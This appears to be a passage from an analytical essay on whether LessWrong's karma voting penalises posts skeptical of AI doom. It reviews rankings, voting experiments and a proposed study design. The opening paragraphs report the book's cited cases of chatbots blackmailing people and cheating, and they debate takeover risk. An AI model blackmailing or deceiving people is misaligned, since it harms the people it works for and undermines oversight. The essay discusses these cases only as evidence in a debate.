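Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, rejected the pessimistic view outright in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They published the essay on the company's website in November as a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They complained that the book offers parables instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI systems will develop alien goals, and support this with cases of chatbots blackmailing people, cheating or praising Hitler. Barnett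 and colleagues replied that humans do all of these things, so the cases better fit a theory of humanlike motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI will produce goals nobody intended, just as evolution selected humans for having descendants but produced creatures who enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answered that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They thought training was more like raising a child, and that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

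According to the book, humanity will get only one try, because a system too weak to kill everyone can't show how a stronger one will behave. Barnett and colleagues saw no reason to expect such a sharp line between weak and strong systems. They pointed out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, but it can't take over the world. They expected AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when people can notice problems and correct them. They concluded that the book's method was closer to theology than to science.

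The essay has weaknesses that LessWrong's readers would have noticed. When someone copied it to the EA Forum, one commenter said that an argument about future systems can be sound even if present systems don't misbehave in the predicted way. Another thought it hardly mattered whether an AI's goals were alien, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too. These are reasonable objections, but the essay's point about training and evolution deserves an answer. Pope made a similar point in 2023 on LessWrong, where readers gave him 364 points.

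LessWrong voters seem to have had no chance to judge the essay when it came out. In *Stephen McAleese's Shortform*, McAleese called it a "high-quality critique" and said he hadn't seen anyone share or discuss it on LessWrong. Barnett could have posted it there himself, but he may have expected a hostile reception, or the company may have preferred to reply to its critics on its own website.

The record contains no well-known outright rejection of pessimistic views that did well on LessWrong, and hardly any that established authors submitted and voters rated very low. The closest thing to a test may be Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay against the idea of an AI takeover, which missed the year's top 50 but still reached the Alignment Forum.

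### A year later

Critiques often did worse in the annual review, which evaluates posts a second time, than they had in karma. Of the 100 posts that made the top 50 by karma in 2022 or 2023, 77 also appear in the review's final results. Of the 69 that weren't critiques, 54 (78 percent) finished in the review's top 50. Only three of the eight critiques did, those by Christiano, Turner and Grace.

Those three did very well, and Turner's rose from 18th by karma to fifth. But the other five ranked far lower than they had by karma. The DeepMind team's opinions and Jotto999's complaint finished below all the other popular 2022 posts that reached the final. In 2023, all three critiques were among the bottom five of the 36 popular posts that reached the final.

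Other posts with high karma have also done badly in the review. "The Waluigi Effect", a strange and much-discussed theory about chatbots, was second by karma in 2023 but doesn't appear in the review's results. Some of the critiques were also bound to become dated, since few people will care after a year what one team thought of one essay or how Yudkowsky had described Japanese monetary policy. Topical posts could still do well. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was 43rd by karma and sixth in the review, while Pope's objections went from 19th to 87th. A reply by the researcher Steven Byrnes to another essay by Pope and Belrose finished 55th, also above Pope's post.

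The difference may come from who votes. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 121 of the 333 voters had at least 1,000 karma, and they cast 56 percent of the votes. The 2023 and 2024 reviews also multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. If senior users are more pessimistic than other readers, critiques would tend to do worse in the review than in everyday voting. Alternatively, more experienced users may be better at recognizing which posts will last. "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes", a dialogue by Zack M. Davis in which an optimist makes many good points against a pessimist, came 15th in 2023, so the voters were willing to hear the optimists' case.

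Eight critiques are too few to settle the question, and two of them were about Yudkowsky's judgment rather than AI. Classifying the posts slightly differently would also change the percentages. Still, a defender of the forums who cites Pope's 364 points as proof of a fair hearing should also mention that the review ranked the post 87th.

### What a popular critique can prove

The success of critiques such as Christiano's and Pope's shows that LessWrong does not bury all criticism of its founder or of the pessimistic view. The user who complained in 2012 had not claimed that it did, and said the question was whether dissent had to clear an unreasonable hurdle, not whether the site tolerated any.

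The success of well-known posts is poor evidence about bias against dissent, because bias would do most of its damage to obscure posts. Suppose that Christiano's opinions lowered his score by 100 points. Without that penalty he would have had 998 points and come first in 2022 instead of second, and people would have drawn the same conclusion from his success. Now suppose that a newcomer's opinions lowered a post's score by just 12 points, as in the earlier example of 100 readers. A post that deserved 8 points would end up at −4, drop out of sight and perhaps bring its author a rate limit.

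The low-scoring critiques are weak evidence for the same reason. The −24 score on omnizoid's post means little without a pessimistic post of similar quality by a similar author to compare it with.

Grace's two posts from 2022 come closer to such a comparison than most, because she wrote both and they appeared within ten weeks of each other. Her argument for slowing down AI got 551 points and came fourth in the review, while her counterarguments got 371 and came 18th. Her reputation can't explain the difference. It might reflect what readers wanted to hear, but the post on slowing down AI also proposed something they could do, and may simply have been better. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger's "Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem" got 362 points, and Adrià's post saying nearly the opposite got fewer than 304. Hubinger leads a safety team at Anthropic and was far better known on the site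 than Adrià, so reputation could account for the whole gap.

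## What do experiments and data on voting show?

Nobody seems to have published an analysis that measures both the stance of LessWrong posts on AI risk and the karma they earned, which would be the most direct test of the complaint. Existing research covers related questions, such as whether early reactions influence later voters and which topics and styles of argument score well.

*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) is the closest study to this question, though it is about style of argument. Na and DeDeo started with Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They used software to group words and phrases that tend to occur together there into six patterns of argument, including personal experience, definitions and probability. They then applied the patterns to 708,807 LessWrong replies and compared the scores.

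The average reply in the LessWrong data had 3.53 points. Replies dominated by personal experience scored 0.54 points above the average. Those dominated by phrases such as "more likely" and "almost certainly" scored 0.37 points below it, even though the site asks newcomers to express their uncertainty. In discussions of AI, personal experience was the only pattern with a statistically significant effect, adding 0.32 points.

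One of the six patterns, which includes "completely irrelevant", "fundamentally wrong" and "never said", is close to how an annoyed critic writes. Replies with this pattern scored below average on Change My View but about the same as others on LessWrong. In LessWrong's AI discussions they scored only 0.15 points lower, which could easily be chance. Replies about definitions also did no worse than average when the subject was AI. So LessWrong readers don't seem to have marked down replies for blunt wording. But phrase counts don't show whose argument the writer was objecting to, so a pessimist who calls a newcomer's idea completely irrelevant is grouped with a skeptic who says the same to Yudkowsky.

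### Do early reactions sway later voters?

In February 2012 a LessWrong user noticed that the site's highest-scoring articles often had a first comment beginning with "upvoted", and suspected that these comments encouraged others to upvote. Someone else pointed out that a good article could cause both the comment and the votes. Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* describes an attempt to find out which explanation was right.

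Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, opened a second account under the name Rhwawn. After publishing a post, Gwern flipped a coin. For heads, Rhwawn commented "Upvoted" and added a generic reason, such as "thorough citation of claims". For tails, Rhwawn wrote "Downvoted" with a reason such as "not very interesting". Rhwawn never actually voted on these posts. Gwern invited eight other frequent authors to do the same with the shared account, and recorded each post's karma after a month. The experiment was meant to last a year, but Gwern lost interest by September. By then it covered 17 posts:

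| First comment | Posts | Mean karma | Median karma | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Upvoted" | 8 | 44.0 | 35.5 | 10 and 120 |
| "Downvoted" | 9 | 20.8 | 19 | 9 and 45 |

The posts with a positive first comment earned more than twice as much karma on average. Much of the difference comes from one post with 120 points. Without it, the positive group's mean falls to 33.1 and the gap shrinks from 23 points to 12.

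Gwern ran several statistical tests, with conflicting results. A test that uses only the order of the scores gives a p-value of 0.11, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 11 percent of the time. Without the popular post, the figure is 20 percent. A Bayesian estimate, also adjusted for that post, put the effect of a negative comment at −12.5 points, with a plausible range from −32 to +7. In another test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was only about two in a million. But that test assumes that the variance of the scores roughly equals their mean, as it would for counts of independent random events. In the negative group the mean is 21 and the variance is 137, so the test greatly overstates the certainty.

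Gwern leaned towards believing there was an effect, because with so few posts only an enormous one could have passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Gwern also warned that the data were scanty, that extreme scores might invalidate the main method, and that there "may or may not be any actual anchoring effect". Every post had a planted comment, so the experiment couldn't show whether praise raised scores or criticism lowered them. Some volunteers also stopped following the procedure. In *LW anchoring experiment maybe*, Kaj Sotala admitted forgetting the comments after the beginning, and Gwern replied that others had lapsed too. Random forgetting wouldn't bias the results, but authors might have been more likely to forget when the coin toss required them to criticize their own posts.

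Gwern thought that a loss of ten points was too small to matter much in practice, for instance by making anyone leave. That was reasonable for authors whose posts earned 20 or 40 points, but losing ten points could push a newcomer's post below zero.

Gwern estimated that the planted positive comments averaged a score of about −0.3 and the negative ones −6.4, although both kinds were equally empty. Gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to badly thought-out criticism but not to fluffy praise. This fits Raemon's account of how readers treat weak dissent, but the negative comments criticized how somebody had written a post, not views about AI.

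At about that time, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor were running a much larger experiment on a news site that had agreed to let them alter its votes. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, they changed the ratings of 101,281 comments at random over five months, on a site that worked much like Reddit but that they couldn't name for legal reasons. Some comments started with an extra upvote and others with an extra downvote. They published the results in *Science* in August 2013.

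An extra upvote made readers 32 percent more likely to vote a comment up and raised final scores by 25 percent on average. An extra downvote had no such lasting effect. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that some readers responded to a low score by downvoting too, while others upvoted to correct it, and the two reactions canceled out in the long run. The effect of upvotes also depended on the topic and on whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

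This is reassuring for dissenters, since it suggests that one hostile early vote does no permanent damage. But a similar experiment on Reddit had a different result. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, used a program that picked a new post every two minutes and either upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. Another program did the same for comments. They checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes:

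| | Effect of one upvote on the final score | Effect of one downvote on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| 93,019 posts | +11% | −5% |
| 96,486 comments | No clear effect | −37% |

The result for comments is less reliable than the result for posts. Each comment was supposed to have the same chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or no vote, but the groups ended up with 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance almost never produces differences that large in a sample of this size, so something must have removed comments from some groups more than others.

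The two experiments probably conflict partly because the sites order comments differently. The news site listed comments by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where it was and readers could upvote it back. Reddit ranks by score, so a downvote also moves a comment out of sight. LessWrong's lists work more like Reddit's. Neither experiment tested a vote as large as a senior LessWrong user's strong downvote.

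These experiments show how a bias among early voters might grow, but they can't show stance bias itself because the researchers assigned the first reactions at random. If the first people to reach a skeptical post on LessWrong are mostly pessimists whose votes carry a lot of weight, some later readers may follow them, including readers who would have liked the post if they had found it at +10. Other readers may vote to offset the early votes. An EA Forum moderator has said that they treat a vote as a judgment on whether something is overrated or underrated, and might downvote a short post at 60 but not the same post at 1. Nobody has measured which response is more common on LessWrong.

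Luck also has a large effect on scores. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) cites research showing that Reddit's users overlooked 52 percent of the links that later became the most popular the first time someone submitted them. A low score on one good critique is therefore very weak evidence of bias, and finding bias requires comparing many posts.

### Studies of topic and framing

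One such comparison used the EA Forum as a measure of quality. In 2025, a user collected 189 posts that authors had published on both the EA Forum and LessWrong between March 6 and September 29. The user divided them into six categories and tried to predict each post's LessWrong karma from its EA Forum karma:

| Category | Posts | LessWrong karma predicted for 100 EA Forum karma |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
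| AI safety: risks, predictions and scenarios | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety: jobs, courses and advice | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 32 | 81 |
| Choosing between causes | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes, mostly animals and biosecurity | 11 | 35 |

The user reported that the model explained 59.4 percent of the variance in LessWrong karma. That sounds impressive, but it doesn't mean what it usually means. The figure comes from this formula:

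share explained = 1 − (squared errors of the model ÷ squared errors of a crude guess)

Normally, the crude guess is that every post gets the average score. But this model had no intercept, so it had to predict zero LessWrong karma for any post with zero EA Forum karma. For such models, statistical software normally uses zero as the crude guess for every post instead. Most LessWrong posts have positive scores, so zero is a very poor guess, and almost any model looks good in comparison.

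Suppose three posts each have 50 points on the EA Forum and have 40, 50 and 60 on LessWrong (these numbers are invented). If the model predicts 50 for all three, its squared errors are 100, 0 and 100, for a total of 200. The ordinary measure compares that total with the error from guessing the average, which is also 200, so the model explains 0 percent of the variance. The other measure compares it with the error from guessing zero, which is 1,600 + 2,500 + 3,600 = 7,700, so the same model explains 97 percent. The user acknowledged that the figure made little sense for this kind of model, and that outliers seemed to strongly influence the results. One announcement of a YouTube channel had 243 points on the EA Forum and 54 on LessWrong.

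The finding that LessWrong's readers prefer AI scenarios to animal welfare is believable, but it doesn't show how they treat dissent. The category for risks and scenarios includes titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* forecast alongside posts that take such forecasts seriously. Posts that predict catastrophe and posts that argue against it would both count as AI safety. The sample also contains only posts whose authors expected to interest both audiences.

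The model would be more useful if it used stances instead of the six topics. If it predicted that a post with 100 points on the EA Forum would get 150 on LessWrong if it was pessimistic and 80 if it was skeptical, the two audiences would clearly have different tastes. But as with omnizoid's post, we couldn't tell which audience was being unfair, because EA Forum voters may also favor some stances.

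Another research group studied how LessWrong's writing about AI risk changed when ChatGPT came out. It collected 884 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after the release on November 30, 2022. The researchers read a selection closely and noticed two ways of framing the danger, which they called abstract and tangible. Abstract posts reasoned philosophically about a future superintelligence that destroys humanity in pursuit of its own goals. Tangible posts used experiments to show how people could misuse existing systems, for example to write malware.

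To sort all the posts, the researchers wrote 32 typical sentences for each framing and used software to measure which set each post resembled more. When they checked 40 posts by hand, the software's labels matched theirs on 85 percent. Because the check was so small, the true rate could be as low as about 70 percent. By the simplest count, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 percent before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent afterward. A smaller shift in the same direction followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Most authors had written posts of both kinds, at least when the researchers included posts that were hard to classify with the software.

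Both framings start from the premise that AI is dangerous. The software had no category for posts arguing that the danger is small, so it would have labeled those abstract or tangible as well. The group didn't study whether either framing scored better. It downloaded the posts' votes and the authors' karma, but used votes only to choose 20 popular posts and comments for its first close reading. Still, the group showed that an outsider can collect the text, votes and author karma for hundreds of posts on AI risk. Someone with the same data would mainly need to add each post's stance and a measure of its quality.

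### Can software grade a post's quality?

Quality is harder to measure than stance, but one project has begun to measure it on the EA Forum. Matt Brooks and two colleagues collected the forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. One of the colleagues, Alejandro Botas, had language models grade every fourth post from 1 to 10 on its reasoning, evidence, precision and several other qualities. The models graded each post using written criteria and some context from earlier posts.

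Botas thought the best check would be to have philosophers grade the same posts, but started with an easier one, seeing whether the models' grades rose and fell with karma. They did to some extent, and the match was closer with more capable models and more careful instructions. Botas took this as a sign that the models were detecting quality, while accepting that karma is a flawed measure of it. The project also produced a list of posts that might be good but overlooked, which would be a sensible place to look for neglected dissent.

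Using this check to study stance bias would be a mistake. If voters mark skeptical posts down, a grader adjusted to agree with the voters will learn to do the same. The researcher would then find that skeptical posts scored as well as their quality deserved, and conclude that there was no bias. One of the project's criteria has a similar problem. It favors posts that are intelligible and well explained but also "epistemically aligned with the reader", and a critic of the readers' way of reasoning will do badly on that last part by definition.

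Botas also warned that a post's text can reveal who wrote it, which helps to predict karma but isn't part of the post's quality. The project also asked the models to estimate each author's fame, and posts by authors rated as more famous tended to get higher grades. Famous authors may write better posts, or the models may have recognized them and given them higher grades for that reason. Hiding the byline won't prevent recognition if authors mention their own earlier work in the post.

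### How someone could measure stance bias

A fair test would compare skeptical posts with pessimistic ones of the same quality, by authors of similar standing, from the same period. Rohin Shah thought he was getting fewer votes on the Alignment Forum because of his viewpoint, but he had no such comparison.

The first step is to label each post's stance. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) did this for 798 Reddit posts about data centers, using a language model that classified 246 as opposing data centers, 96 as favoring them and 456 as taking no position. Opponents' posts had significantly higher scores, but the proportion of votes that were upvotes was about the same for every group, so opponents seem to have attracted more voters. A study of LessWrong should therefore record the number of votes as well as the score. It should also give separate labels to posts that doubt the danger from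 AI, posts that only expect slower AI progress, and posts that attack the community, since readers may treat them very differently.

*Experiment changing minds vs preaching to the choir* found in older LessWrong data that articles with a score of −1 averaged about 20 comments, while those with a score of +1 averaged about nine. Slightly unpopular posts evidently got attention, though perhaps not the kind their writers wanted. A study that measured success only by comments might therefore conclude that LessWrong favored dissent.

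Next, people need to grade the posts without seeing the author's name or the score. Pessimists and skeptics disagree about what counts as a good argument, so the graders should include both, and the researcher should repeat the analysis with each group's grades. If skeptical posts get lower scores than they deserve even by the pessimists' grades, the site's defenders will find that hard to dismiss. If the bias appears only with the skeptics' grades, the dispute is about the standards for judging arguments.

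The researcher also has to account for other things that affect votes, such as length and tone. *Should you write longer comments* found that longer contributions to LessWrong scored higher, although its readers disagreed about whether they were also more insightful. *The Language of Approval* (2025) analyzed 11 million Reddit posts, controlling for timing and the author's reputation, and found that needlessly complicated, tentative or toxic language reduced upvotes. LessWrong voters may well be kinder to tentative writers, but a researcher who ignored rudeness would mistake reactions to insults for disagreement with opinions.

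Comparing skeptics with pessimists who have the same karma adjusts for the extra votes that well-known authors get, but it can also hide some of the bias the study is looking for. If voters are biased against skeptics, a skeptic with 500 karma may have written better posts to get there than a pessimist with 500. The researcher should use each author's karma on the day of publication and report the results both with and without this adjustment.

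The whole comparison then fits into one equation:

score = a + b × grade + c × skeptical + d × (grade × skeptical) + adjustments for author karma, date, length and tone

Here "skeptical" is 1 for a skeptical post and 0 for a pessimistic one. The effect of stance is c for a hypothetical post with a grade of zero, and it changes by d with each one-unit increase in grade. If Raemon's account of the site is right, c should be negative and d positive, because readers punish weak dissent but reward good dissent. If c is negative and d is zero, skeptical posts get fewer points than pessimistic ones by the same amount at every grade.

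Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a researcher has 300 posts by similar authors, and that every post is either weak, with a grade of 3, or strong, with a grade of 8:

| | Pessimistic posts | Skeptical posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 posts, average score 12 | 80 posts, average score 2 | 10 |
| Strong | 100 posts, average score 60 | 20 posts, average score 58 | 2 |
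| All | 200 posts, average score 36 | 100 posts, average score 13.2 | 22.8 |

A critic who looked only at the last row would say that skepticism costs 22.8 points. But most of the skeptical posts in this example are weak. If voters had treated them exactly like pessimistic posts, 80 would have averaged 12 and 20 would have averaged 60, for an overall average of 21.6. So quality accounts for 14.4 points of the gap and stance for the other 8.4. The equation for these posts is:

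score = −16.8 + 9.6 × grade − 14.8 × skeptical + 1.6 × (grade × skeptical)

The penalty for skepticism shrinks by 1.6 points with each grade, from 10 points for weak posts to 2 for strong ones. This would support Raemon's description of how voters behave. It would also support the complaint, since the larger penalty would fall mostly on beginners.

Grading mistakes could easily make the study find a bias that doesn't exist. Suppose weak posts average 12 points and strong ones 60, whatever their stance, but the graders put one post in five in the wrong group. Of the pessimistic posts they call strong, 80 are strong and 20 are weak, so the group averages 50.4. Of the skeptical posts they call strong, 16 are strong and 16 are weak, because there were so many weak ones to misjudge. That group averages 36. The study would show a bias of 14.4 points against strong skeptical posts, caused entirely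 by the graders' mistakes. Having several people grade each post would reduce the problem and show how often they disagree.

The study would also need roughly 390 posts on each side to detect a 12-point bias reliably, if the scores of comparable posts typically differ from their average by about 60 points (another invented figure). LessWrong has plenty of pessimistic posts, but a researcher might have to combine several years of posts to find that many skeptical ones.

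### The posts that never appear

Even a careful study can make a biased site look fair if blunt skeptics' posts never reach the voters. In the invented example, suppose that half of the 80 weak skeptical posts are blunt and average −6, while the other half are polite and average 10. Together they average 2, which is 10 points below the weak pessimistic posts. If the blunt authors give up or moderators reject their posts, only the 40 polite posts remain, and the gap falls from 10 points to 2 even though the voters haven't changed.

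Adjusting for tone wouldn't solve this, because the researcher needs some blunt skeptics in the data to find out whether voters punish them more than they punish blunt pessimists.

A fair site can also look biased if strong skeptical posts are missing from it. Some of the most capable skeptics publish elsewhere, as Barnett and colleagues did. If the remaining skeptical posts are slightly worse in ways the graders miss, their lower scores will look like bias against skeptics.

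A researcher could fill part of the gap with the public log of rejected posts. Graders could judge those posts along with the published ones, to show whether moderators rejected a larger share of skeptical posts than of pessimistic posts with the same grade. Gerald Monroe's tally of people under rate limits didn't include this kind of comparison. Posts that were never written are harder to study, though a survey of people who have stopped contributing might find some of their reasons for stopping.

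The staff could avoid many of these difficulties by running an experiment in which the software hides authors' names and scores from a random half of readers. LessWrong's readers were already discussing "anti-kibitzing", which hides information such as other people's votes, when Gwern was planning the Rhwawn test in 2012. Comparing how the two halves voted on the same posts would show how much reputation and earlier votes contribute to any gap between skeptics and pessimists, without anyone having to grade the posts. The experiment wouldn't remove the effect of the stance itself, since readers would still see what each post argued.

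### Does disagreement leak into karma?

Comments have separate agreement votes, so their karma can be compared with how much readers agreed with them. *Overall karma vs agreement karma* found a strong relationship between the two scores on the EA Forum in the year agreement voting began there. Comments that readers agreed with usually had high karma too.

Karma and agreement may rise together because people upvote whatever they agree with. But a user in the discussion pointed out that this would also happen when everyone votes as the designers hoped, if readers tend to agree with true claims and true claims tend to be more useful. Another user thought the main reason was the number of readers. A comment that 1,000 people see can collect many votes of both kinds, while one that 20 people see will have low totals for both.

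Comparing comments of about the same age within the same discussion would account for most of the difference in who read them. Blind grades could then help account for differences in usefulness. Suppose two comments have the same grade and appeared under the same post on the same day. One has an agreement score of +15 and 20 karma, while the other has an agreement score of −15 and 12 karma. If that 8-point gap were typical of many such pairs, it would suggest that voters gave less karma to comments they disagreed with, though they might instead have noticed errors that the graders missed.

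LessWrong added agreement voting to comments but not posts in June 2022, which provides a better test. If people had been downvoting skeptical comments to express disagreement, some should have switched to the new button, and the karma of skeptical comments should have risen. The karma of skeptical posts should have stayed about the same, apart from any general change in opinion.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skeptical comments earned 30 percent less karma than equally good pessimistic ones before the change and 10 percent less afterward, while the gap for posts grew from 30 to 35 percent. The best estimate would be that the agreement vote reduced the penalty on skeptical comments by 25 percentage points, the 20 by which the gap for comments shrank plus the 5 by which the gap for posts grew. This would also suggest that an agreement vote could help skeptical posts. The researcher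 should look only at the months around the change, because ChatGPT brought in new readers at the end of November, and should leave out the threads on which the team had already tested the agreement vote.

The site's staff can check who cast each vote, so they could run a more precise test by comparing how pessimists and skeptics voted on the same skeptical comment. Then neither the comment's quality nor its author's reputation could explain a difference between the two groups.

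*Measuring open-mindedness* analysed votes on a small politics site that its author ran and whose users were LessWrong members. Software divided the users into two camps according to their votes, and one camp then seemed 27 percent more willing to upvote its opponents. Critics replied that the method itself might have produced this difference, because the camps were defined by the same votes that were being compared. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to identify the camps from what people had written, not from how they had voted. Critics also doubted that anyone could tell whether the more generous camp was more open-minded or was just reading better arguments from the other side.

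The same doubt would apply on LessWrong. If pessimists scored skeptical comments lower than skeptics did, the votes alone wouldn't show which camp had judged them correctly. But the staff could recalculate every score as if the two camps had equal voting power to see how many skeptical posts had dropped out of sight only because the pessimists had more votes.
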